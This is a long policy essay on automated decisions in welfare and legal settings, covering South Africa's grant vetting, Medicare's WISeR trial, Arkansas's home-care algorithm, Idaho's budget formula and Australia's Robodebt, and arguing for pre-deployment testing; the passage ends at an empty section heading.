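# Automated decisions on disability benefits and legal rulings: the case for technical scrutiny before deployment

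## Which decisions are being handed to computers, and the terms needed to discuss them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that is made wholly or mainly by a computer system. Governments use such systems to grant and stop welfare payments, set how much care a disabled person receives, raise debts against people, and pick claimants for fraud checks. Some courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and they have begun to be used in private arbitration to draft rulings.

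An official assessing a claim for disability benefit first finds the facts, such as what condition the claimant has, how far she can walk, and whether she can wash and cook without help. The official then applies a rule, for instance that a person who cannot walk 50 metres gets a higher rate. The rest requires evaluative judgements, which are decisions that involve weighing circumstances or exercising discretion, and not only checking facts against a fixed rule. If the claimant can cook on good days but not on bad ones, someone has to judge how much help she needs.

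A judge also decides questions of fact, such as whether the defendant signed the contract, and applies rules, such as the time limit for suing. But facts alone do not settle whether the defendant took reasonable care, or whether an accused person is safe to release before trial.

These tasks are harder to separate than they look, which causes much of the trouble with automated decisions. For example, a bank statement can show whether a woman's account received more than 624 rand last month, but not whether that money was income if her brother sent it to pay for a funeral.

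### Kinds of system

The oldest systems run on fixed rules that a programmer writes in advance. New Zealand's welfare ministry uses one to renew an unemployment payment if the client meets every criterion on a list. Anyone with access to the code can trace how such a program reached a result. But if the programmer misread the law, the program repeats the error in every case it handles.

A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the rule in a learned model by adjusting the model until its outputs fit a large set of past cases. Suppose a welfare office has 100,000 old claims and knows which of them were wrong. A model trained on them might give a new claim, from a self-employed tenant who has moved twice in a year, a score of 0.12, because about 12 in 100 similar claims were wrong. The score does not show whether this tenant's claim is wrong. It is a risk score, which estimates how likely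 a person is to do something, such as reoffend or claim incorrectly.

A language model is a learned model trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text. Given a building contract, an invoice and two letters of complaint, it can draft a ruling with reasons, which has the form of an evaluative judgement. A fixed-rule program could use those documents only after someone had turned them into form fields and numbers.

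Automated legal decisions predate most of the debate about them. Langford's *Taming the Digital Leviathan* traces them to 1972, when Norway was already calculating housing benefits without human involvement. In the 1980s the computer scientist Marek Sergot and colleagues turned Britain's nationality law into a program that asked users a series of ordered questions to reach a legal answer. Progress slowed in the 1990s because the law was too intricate for the programming methods of the time, and money and digital platforms were scarce. Both constraints later eased. By 2019 Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, could cite 1,132 eligibility errors in Ontario's welfare software and half a million flawed debt notices in Australia. Many American courts were by then using COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Writing in 2020, Langford urged caution about such lists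 of failures, because he had difficulty finding evidence of the Ontario errors in later audit reports and wondered whether the province had simply fixed them.

### What the operator can do

The operator is the official, assessor, clinician or judge who works with the system. An override is the operator's power to replace the system's result in an individual case. Four arrangements are common.

- There is no operator. The system issues the result and nobody looks at the case beforehand.
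- There is an operator who cannot override. A person interviews the claimant and enters the answers, and the system returns a binding output, a result that no operator may change when it is issued. Australia's aged-care assessments work this way.
- There is an operator who may reject the result but usually accepts it. The system gives an advisory output, such as a score or a recommendation. The worry here is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a system's result when the evidence in front of them should make them doubt it.
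- The system only selects cases for attention. It flags a claim, and an official investigates and decides. The flag takes nothing away by itself, though it does settle who has to go through an investigation.

The regulations usually specify whether an output is binding or advisory, and the table gives these formal arrangements. To find out how often an operator with forty files to clear actually disagrees with the output, somebody has to count the cases.

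| Decision | Example | Operator involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility for a benefit | South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant (2026) | No operator in the bank check |
| Eligibility for a treatment | WISeR, a trial in US Medicare (2026) | A clinician must review each refusal and may reject the recommendation |
| Level of support | Australia's aged-care assessments (since late 2025) | Operator cannot override |
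| Debt recovery | A past case: Australia's automated welfare debts, which the government abandoned by 2020 | No operator for most notices |
| Sanctions | New Zealand's Traffic Light System of penalties for benefit recipients (2025) | No operator for the steps that ministers agreed to automate |
| Selection for investigation | Britain's model for scoring requests for benefit advances (2025) | System only selects cases |
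| Bail and sentencing | Risk scores such as COMPAS in American courts | Judge may reject the score |
| Private arbitration | The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator for some construction disputes (since late 2025) | A human arbitrator reviews the draft and may change it |

### Three current schemes

South Africa has used a system without an operator on a national scale, to vet applicants for its Social Relief of Distress grant. The grant began in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for adults of working age who could not support themselves. It pays R370 a month (about US$23) to about 8 million people, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). Judge Twala's High Court ruling on the vetting, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), gives the fullest account of how it worked.

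From April 2022 people could apply only online. The social security agency, SASSA, matched each applicant against government databases, including those of the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. A match could lead to refusal, and the agency did not check whether the entry was still correct or why the applicant was listed. The agency also ran an automated check with the applicant's bank. If the month's deposits exceeded the threshold, R624 since August 2022, the applicant got nothing. If the bank check and the databases gave different results, the agency used the bank result.

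Applicants could appeal, but the regulations barred new evidence, so someone refused because of an out-of-date entry could not send in the document that would correct it. These applicants had very little contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn why a decision was made and have it corrected.

In January 2025 Twala declared the database checks, the bank check, the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. Both sides had accepted that the databases were unreliable. He found that the bank check treated every deposit as income, including one-off gifts and money the applicant was holding for relatives. He ruled that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. He did not strike down the application form's questions about money received, because he saw nothing wrong in asking them.

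The applicants alleged some malfunctions, such as the bank check registering income where none had arrived, but most of what the judge condemned was the system doing what the agency intended. As the court described it, the vetting consisted of matching names and comparing deposits with a threshold, which needed no learned model, although the legal scholar Mark Gaffley treats the case as a warning about AI in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

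Gaffley also attributes a drastic fall in the number of successful applicants to the new digital process. I am less sure, because the figures suggest another explanation.

That attribution is only partly correct. Between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. About 69% of applications were approved in both months, so approvals fell because fewer people applied. Online-only access may explain some of the drop in applications, but the same regulations also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, and the totals don't show how much each change contributed.

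The National Treasury defended the bank check as a guard against fraud and the most reliable proof of income available for a scheme of that size. On appeal, the government warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to allAfrica's report of the hearing, *South Africa*. In reply, the applicants cited a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals against refusal, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). The 99% rejection rate is weak evidence that nearly all the original refusals were right, because nobody could submit anything new on appeal. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. On 25 November, the government was still waiting for the ruling, Damons reported.

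New Zealand is extending automation through legislation, with more safeguards stated in advance. Since July 2023, the law has expressly allowed its Ministry of Social Development to automate decisions about some child support payments. A Bill the government introduced in 2026 would extend this authority to rules-based decisions generally, with a planned start on 1 July 2026, according to Work and Income's *Modernising our processes*. A rules-based decision here means one with clear criteria and no discretion. The ministry has promised to tell clients when it has used automation, and a person will carry out any review.

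For some payments, an operator seems to add little. The Ministry of Social Development (2025), in a regulatory impact statement on the change, estimated that granting the Winter Energy Payment by hand to more than 900,000 people would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. Each would make roughly 38 grants per working day, which leaves little time for judgement.

The ministry acknowledged that it already used automation in some processes that involve discretionary decisions, including medical reviews for health-related benefits. The system requests a new medical certificate and stops the payment if neither the certificate nor a good reason for the delay arrives in time. Officials conceded that some disabled people may struggle to meet the deadline. Clients can get up to 40 more working days if they ask before their current medical cover expires. Deciding whether a reason is good enough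 requires an evaluative judgement, but that judgement is made only for clients who make contact, so a client too ill to ring the office may lose the payment before anyone has considered the reason.

Ministers had also agreed to automate some aspects of the Traffic Light System, which penalises benefit recipients who miss their obligations. The Ministry of Social Development added that the effect of automation is hard to separate from the effect of the rules it administers. The same difficulty applies to the South African figures.

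The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans and some disabled people. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) announced a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Since January 2026, providers in six states have had to seek approval before certain procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, or face a review before payment. The scheme requires a clinician's review before a refusal.

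Six private companies use AI and machine learning to check the requests against Medicare's coverage rules. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, CMS maintains that AI does not make the final decision to refuse payment, which requires a licensed clinician. The article cites rising costs as a reason for scrutiny, with average spending per skin-substitute service increasing from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

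*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the companies' pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim, though a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Critics cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that busy clinicians frequently defer to the AI. Counting how often WISeR's clinicians reject the AI's recommendations to refuse a request would test that claim.

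The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says about 1,000 pages of them show widespread delays, denials and reports of harm to patients. The group is a critic of the scheme, but the agency's own letters describe similar problems. Hanson reports that between January and March, CMS challenged four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denial.

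HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured the program's effect on care by comparing the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. Steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other covered services fell by 19.5%. The comparison measures the effect of the whole program, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring prior authorization at all. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

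### Two kinds of error

That open question is which of two errors the scheme is making. A wrongful refusal denies, cuts or reclaims something a person is entitled to, while a wrongful grant gives a person something they are not entitled to. Medicare set up WISeR to reduce wrongful grants, but a 15% fall in injections could come from fewer wrongful grants, more wrongful refusals, or any mixture of the two. For a given quality of evidence, a stricter test usually reduces wrongful grants but increases wrongful refusals.

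Error rates also depend on what one divides by. The applicants in South Africa relied on a 2021 estimate that the grant's vetting wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. By the same estimate, these wrongful rejections might have made up almost all rejections at the time. Nearly every refusal could therefore have been wrong even though most eligible people got their money. The estimate is a rough guide at best, because it was based on the age of the unemployment data and the rate at which people change jobs, and it predates the 2022 rules.

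A technologist, meaning anyone with the technical skill to build, test, buy or audit such a system, can look for both errors before the system affects anyone. One method is a shadow run, in which the system processes real cases without affecting their outcomes, and staff compare its results with human decisions. A difference doesn't show whether the system or the person was wrong, so someone still has to examine the cases where they differ.

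### The precautionary principle

How much of this checking should come before launch depends partly on who should bear the burden of uncertainty. The precautionary principle is one family of answers to that question. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "the principle of foresight", and spread into international agreements on pollution and the environment.

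The weak form of the precautionary principle is that lack of proof is no reason to omit safeguards where serious harm is plausible. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a version limited to cost-effective measures. Under the weak form, a ministry could not refuse to create an appeal process merely because nobody had yet proved that its system would make mistakes.

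The strong form moves the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity and requires them to show that it is safe before it goes ahead. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, assigns the burden this way. Under this form, a ministry would have to produce evidence of acceptable error rates before its system decided any claims. Without that evidence, the existing procedure would stay in place.

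## Arkansas: a program that set disabled people's hours of home care

On 1 January 2016, the American state of Arkansas began using a computer program instead of nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received each week. The care came through ARChoices, part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. It paid an aide, sometimes a relative, to help people wash, dress, eat and get out of bed, so that they could stay out of a nursing home. ARChoices served about 8,800 people by May 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

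Before 2013 a nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and chose the hours of care, up to 56 a week for disabled adults under 65. From 2013 the nurse had to work through more than 280 questions, on a form called ArPath, but still chose the hours. *ARChoices*, a 2017 handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the claimants, explains that from 2016 the nurse asked the same questions but the program set the hours. The program's output was binding, as it is in Australia's aged-care assessments.

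### From answers to hours

The program turned a home visit into a weekly allotment in four steps.

1. The nurse scored the answers. For daily tasks such as eating or using the toilet, the scale generally ran from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Other questions covered diagnoses, treatments such as dialysis, and recent symptoms such as fever.
2. The program picked out about 60 items and ignored the rest.
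3. It ran those items through a flowchart of if-then rules, 16 pages long in print, which ended in one of 23 "Resource Utilization Groups".
4. It looked up the hours for that group in a table. Everyone in the group got the same number.

Brant Fries, a health researcher at the University of Michigan, began developing the grouping method in the 1980s, originally for nursing homes. His rules set only the ratio of care between groups. If one group needed three times as much care as another, a state could give them 30 hours and 10, or 45 and 15. Arkansas's Department of Human Services chose the actual hours. According to Legal Aid's handout, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set them.

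Grouping also meant that some single answers could greatly change a person's hours. A score of 3 generally meant "limited assistance" and 4 meant "extensive assistance". Scoring 3 instead of 4 on a handful of items moved some people into a group with dozens fewer hours a month. A point for a fever in the previous three days, or for an open pressure sore, could change a person's hours for the whole year, according to The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021). Fries replied that some people will always fall near a boundary, which is true of any system with groups. It is still odd for a fever that clears up within days to affect someone's care months later.

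The nurses kept some discretion. They still judged, for example, whether a client who needed steadying on the way to the toilet was getting "limited" or "extensive" help. But they no longer knew how that judgement would affect the client's hours of care, because nobody had told them which answers counted.

### The claimants

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and served as an alderman in the small town of Cash, received 56 hours of home care a week when nurses set his hours. The program cut this by 43%, to 32 hours, though his condition had not changed, according to Brown, Richardson and colleagues in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*. His mother had given up her job to look after him, and her pay depended on his allotted hours.

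Tammy Dobbs, who also has cerebral palsy and lives alone, went from 56 hours to 32 as well. When she protested, the assessor said this was what the computer showed. Dobbs told The Guardian that she had to train herself to use the toilet at set times.

In 2016 Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, sued in federal court. In July Judge D. P. Marshall ruled that Ledgerwood lacked standing in his circumstances at the time, but barred the department from reducing Jacobs's care before the trial, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). Seven people, including Ledgerwood, then brought a second case in state court. They alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They described going without food, sitting in soiled clothing and missing the regular turning that prevents bed sores.

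Those figures describe people who went to a lawyer, and people with large cuts are the most likely to do that. A department review in May 2016 found that 47% of beneficiaries, roughly 4,000 people, had lost hours. Legal Aid complained that the department never released the size of the cuts or of other people's increases, so nobody outside the department could tell whether the programme as a whole had become less generous.

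### How the errors came to light

The federal trial lasted three days in October 2016. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer, asked Fries whether he could sort a client's assessment into a group himself. Fries did this for Jacobs, and his answer differed from the department's. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation and that the department would restore Jacobs's hours.

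The department had hired a software company, the Center for Information Management, to implement the rules, and the company had installed a version that ignored diabetes. That version had been running for almost ten months. Fries later reported to the state that about 19% of beneficiaries had lost out because of the omission. He did not call it an error, because New York used the same version and he thought the choice between the two was close, though his report rated the version with diabetes a slightly better match for Arkansas. An official later said he believed the state was still leaving diabetes out. Even if Fries was right about the two versions, it is troubling that the department learned only in court which one it was using.

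A test on 20 randomly chosen clients before launch would very likely have caught this omission. Staff could have sorted each client by hand under the intended rules and compared the results with the software's. If the omission affected 19% of clients, a sample of 20 would have had about a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.81²⁰) of including at least one of them.

The second fault was that the company had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, so hundreds of people got the wrong hours, mostly too few. Its president acknowledged this as "an error on our part". The Markup (2020) credits advocates working on the lawsuit with discovering both faults. Kesselring's *The People vs Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a blog post and so a weaker source, says that cerebral palsy went uncounted for nearly two years.

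If this error affected 300 of 8,000 clients, a random sample of 20 would have missed all of them nearly half the time. A better test would use invented clients. A tester writes two questionnaires that differ only in the diagnosis, choosing the other answers so that the written rules put the two clients in different groups. The tester then checks that the software does the same. The rules contain about 60 items, so a tester could cover them all in a few days.

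De Liban also alleged that getting sicker could lower a person's hours. He said pneumonia could send someone down a different branch of the flowchart and into a group with less care. Fries denied it. A computer could have settled the dispute by taking each stored questionnaire, worsening one answer at a time and listing every case in which the hours fell. For 8,000 clients and 60 items, that is about half a million calculations, which takes very little computing with rules this simple.

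Other mistakes came from how assessors filled in the questionnaire. Legal Aid's lawyers found that an assessor had recorded no foot problems for a client who was an amputee. In another case, an assessor marked a double amputee as having no mobility problem because he could get around in a wheelchair. Checking the code would not have revealed either mistake, but having a second nurse assess the same clients independently might have. It would also have tested De Liban's claim that people whose condition had not changed received wildly different scores from one assessment to the next. Fries said studies suggest this rarely happens.

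The department was also well placed to do a shadow run. Its nurses had been filling in ArPath and choosing hours themselves since 2013, so its files should have held thousands of sets of answers, each with the hours a nurse had chosen. Running the program on those files in 2015 would have shown how many people stood to lose care, how much they would lose, and which diagnoses they had. *Challenging the Machine* by Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) recommends this sort of pilot on real data before deployment. Arkansas did its count in May 2016, after people had already lost their aides.

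Appeals were no substitute for testing. De Liban said that at one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly Legal Aid clients who argued on procedural grounds. If the people who appealed were typical, the diabetes omission alone would have harmed about 37 of them, and they had no way to know it. According to Legal Aid, the head of the division that ran the programme and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. A hearing officer could check whether the nurse had written down the right answers, but had little way to check what the software did with them.

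The lawsuit that did expose the fault was expensive and required far more work than Fries's check, which had taken part of a day. Marshall ordered the state to pay $83,787.30 for depositions and 378.9 hours of legal work, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2017). That was only half the legal fees Legal Aid had asked for, partly because it had not won on every claim.

### What the courts decided

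None of the main rulings turned on whether the program gave people the right number of hours.

In the federal case, Jacobs argued that the department had not properly told her why her hours had changed, and that it lacked "ascertainable standards", meaning written criteria detailed enough for someone to judge whether a decision was fair. She won on the first point and lost on the second, according to Justia's *Jacobs v. Gillespie*. Marshall required future notices to refer to the client's own assessment, the group and the algorithm, in as much detail as was reasonably practicable. The department was able to comply by explaining the cuts better. Dobbs got her hours back after the ruling but lost them again once the new notices were ready.

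The state case concerned how the department had made the rule. Arkansas law requires an agency to give public notice before adopting a rule, and the claimants said that the department's 2015 notice never mentioned the new way of setting hours. A trial judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily stopped the department from cutting the seven claimants' care, and in November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. According to Midpage's (2017) summary, the court held that the dispute was live because the cuts had already happened, that money could not repair the harm, that the claimants would probably succeed on the notice argument, and that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals first. The finding of irreparable harm comes closest to a judgement on the program itself, but the cuts would have hurt these people even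 if the program had followed its rules perfectly.

In his final ruling on 14 May 2018, Griffen barred the department from using the program for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. Legislators approved an emergency rule the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen blocked that too and held the department in contempt. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the Supreme Court overturned the contempt order in 2019, over a dissent by Chief Justice Dan Kemp, who thought the department had gone to the legislature to get around the ruling. Brown and colleagues write that the department had meanwhile used the ordinary procedure to bring back an amended version, five months after the emergency rule.

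Winning on the issue of notice therefore gave the claimants time and some publicity, and the publicity may have mattered more. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side, says that press coverage pushed the state to fix errors in the algorithm and that the legislature eventually told the department to abandon it.

### Were the nurses inconsistent?

Arkansas defended the change by arguing that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and arbitrariness and that the new assessment was "much more objective", according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The argument is plausible, because two nurses who can each choose any number of hours up to 56 will sometimes choose very different numbers for the same client, and a client assigned the stricter one has a real grievance.

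But the state offered little evidence of how large the problem was, and recipients said there was no evidence of such bias in Arkansas. To measure it, the department could have had pairs of nurses separately assess a few hundred clients, compared the hours they chose, and then compared the hours the program produced from each nurse's answers. If the program's hours differed less than the nurses' did, the program was more consistent. It still might not have been more accurate, because software that ignores diabetes makes the same error for every client who has it.

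Fries made a different and stronger argument when he told The Guardian that his method divides whatever money the state provides, as fairly as possible, among people with different levels of need. It does not calculate how many hours a person needs. On this view, a nurse who is generous to one client uses hours that another client may need more, and only a common rule can prevent that. This seems right as a case for having a formula, but it does little to defend the department, which used the formula to tell individuals how much care they would get. A fair share of an inadequate budget can still leave someone unable to get out of bed. The cuts may not have saved money either. By the department's own estimates, an ARChoices client cost $18,170 on average and a person in a nursing home or other institution cost $50,100, so each cut that forced someone into a nursing home would have cost more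 than it saved.

Fries, who designed the method, had also advised keeping existing clients on their old hours, or at least changing their hours gradually, and giving staff some room to change the results. He said Arkansas ignored this advice, and he called what it did "really stupid".

The department had a partial excuse. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. After Griffen's ruling, a CMS official wrote that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. That ruled out going back to letting nurses set the hours at their discretion, but it may not have ruled out letting a nurse correct the program in exceptional cases, with written reasons.

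### Idaho's budget formula

In Idaho, a court did examine the quality of the calculation. In 2011 the state adopted a tool that turned an assessment of a disabled person's needs into an annual care budget. It refused to disclose the formula, which was in an Excel spreadsheet. Larkin Seiler, who has cerebral palsy, saw his budget fall from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action for more than 4,000 people, the court learned that the state had built the formula on 733 of its initial 3,512 records, about 21%, because it considered only those complete and reliable. Brown and colleagues report that the judge found this sample small and unrepresentative. Assessors copied data by hand from about 17 pages onto worksheets, which made mistakes likely. The state also didn't update the formula each year as costs changed or check whether the budgets met people's needs.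 In 2016 the court held that the results were so unreliable that they violated the constitutional right to due process. It also told the state to provide claimants with a suitable person to help them challenge reductions. Seiler's original budget was restored and frozen, but in 2021 Idaho was still working on a replacement for the tool under the court's supervision.

### What Arkansas uses instead

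Arkansas replaced its program in January 2019 with the Arkansas Independent Assessment. A nurse from a private company, Optum, asks the questions, and an algorithm sorts people into tiers that determine whether they are eligible for care. The department then allocates care through an individual service plan, according to Counsel Stack's *Elder v. Putnam*. The algorithm therefore now affects whether people get care rather than how many hours they get, and a mistake can leave someone without any care. The claimants' lawyers say that the new system found 30% of the people enrolled ineligible, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. They sued again, and the state settled for almost $500,000 and promised clearer notices, a better appeals process and records of key statistics.

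In 2017, clients kept their existing care during an appeal only if they filed within ten days of the notice, and they owed the state for that care if they lost. Under a later rule proposal from the Arkansas Department of Human Services, care continues automatically during an appeal unless the client opts out.

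## Robodebt and cancelled job-seeker payments: software that departed from the law

Arkansas's software miscoded cerebral palsy, so it broke the rules the state meant it to apply. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare, worked much as its designers intended, but that design was unlawful. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the federal government used it to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). A later Australian system became unlawful because Parliament changed the law and the software stayed the same.

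### How income averaging created debts

Two departments matter here. Human Services paid benefits and ran the scheme, while Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law.

Australian law based a person's benefit on what they actually earned each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings fortnightly. Robodebt compared these reports with the tax office's annual totals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) divides the process into five steps.

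1. Human Services took a person's annual pay from tax office records.
2. The system spread that pay evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. This is income averaging.
3. It compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. Where the average was higher, Human Services invited the person to prove that she had not under-reported.
5. If she did not prove it, Human Services demanded back the benefit that the supposed extra income would have cancelled.

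Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, at A$2,000 each. She then loses her job and lawfully claims benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. If a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would cut it by A$450. The system therefore calculates a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

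Averaging gives the correct total for her year, but it overstates her income in the half when she wasn't working and understates it in the half when she was. The errors don't cancel out, because she received no benefit while she was working, so there is nothing to credit her with for that half.

The example assumes that the system spread her pay over the full year. The Federal Court describes the period only as "specified". If that period had matched the dates of her job, the averaging would have stopped before her claim began. Even then, averaging gives the right income for each fortnight only if someone earned the same amount throughout the period, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

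Human Services had fair reason to ask questions when two sets of records did not match, but it acted unlawfully when it treated a person's average income as their real income and raised a debt on that alone. The government has since admitted that it had no proper legal basis for doing so.

### From the officer to the recipient

Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for pay records. The automated process removed both steps. The plan depended on this, because Human Services could not have done as many checks as it proposed if its staff had to find out what each person had earned. The briefing that ministers received in February 2015 projected 866,857 checks and savings of about A$1 billion.

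Recipients had to disprove the alleged debts, although normally whoever claims a debt has to prove it. Failing to reply counted against them, even if the letter had gone to an old address. Some of the alleged overpayments dated from the 2010–11 tax year, so recipients might need payslips more than five years old. Human Services then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average.

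Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry. She wrote that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

Some of the 433,000 people did owe money. The latest court settlement has a separate category for people whose recalculated debts were at least as large as the sum the government had already collected. Human Services could have lawfully pursued those people with proper evidence. All 433,000 faced unlawful demands, but the court's figures don't show how many were in this category, so the total is only a rough measure of how many demands were wrong.

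### Five years of warnings

Human Services officials set out the main features of the scheme in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. They described it to Social Services that October. By November, Social Services' own lawyers had advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might be inconsistent with it. Policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. Both groups could raise these concerns from a description of the idea, without needing to see any code.

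In February 2015 Human Services put the proposal to Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services and later prime minister. Its briefing included Social Services' view that the law needed to change. On 20 February he agreed that the two departments should work on the policy and the legislation. By 3 March officials had drafted a budget proposal that did not mention averaging. They wrote in it that no legislation was needed and that "the new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

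By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning whether the debts were accurate and legal. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry, which was the best chance to stop Robodebt early. The Royal Commission found that Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff that month without mentioning the 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman asked for legal advice in February, Social Services sent the 2014 opinion with a new, more favourable one, and falsely said that the proposal had changed in between. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law, and the scheme resumed.

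An outside examiner had therefore answered the relevant question incorrectly, largely because he relied on the departments he was examining to tell him what they knew. Ministers could now cite his report when anyone complained.

In 2018 a new head of Human Services, Renee Leon, raised the scheme's legality with the department's chief counsel. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government ended the scheme that November, five years after the first legal warning.

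### Who knew

The Royal Commission found that Morrison knew the proposal still involved averaging and knew of the advice that it needed legislation. It said he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he never asked why the need for legislation had disappeared, in an account the Federal Court quotes at length. The Commission also found that Alan Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services in 2016, had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

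In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. A watchdog found that the anti-corruption commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge then recommended an investigation, which began in April 2025.

In findings published in March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither for prosecution because key admissions they had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

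It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services when the scheme began. Whether someone acted corruptly is a narrower question than whether a minister did his job properly, so the Royal Commission's criticism of Morrison still stands.

### Refunds and two settlements

After ending the scheme, the government cancelled the debts based on averaging and promised to repay what it had over-collected. The refunds did not address the distress the demands had caused. A class action over the scheme settled for about A$112 million, which a judge approved in June 2021 and the government paid in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

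The claimants had settled without seeing many of the documents that the Royal Commission later made public. In September 2024 two of them, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal against the settlement. They argued that the documents supported a claim of misfeasance in public office. This claim requires proof, among other things, that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care whether they were.

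The parties agreed a new settlement in September 2025, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. On top of the earlier A$112 million, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for running the settlement and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. Because the case settled, no court has ruled on the misfeasance claim, though Justice Beach thought it was stronger from 2017 onwards.

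People who paid money towards an unlawful debt can get A$1,750 without proving any further loss, unless their recalculated debt was at least as large as what the government had collected. People excluded by that condition, and people from whom the government collected nothing, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

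Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered by the time the court approved the settlement. The company that funded the litigation gets A$35 million of the compensation, leaving an average of about A$3,500 per person if everyone who registered qualifies. The court expects the last individual payments by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

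### The Targeted Compliance Framework

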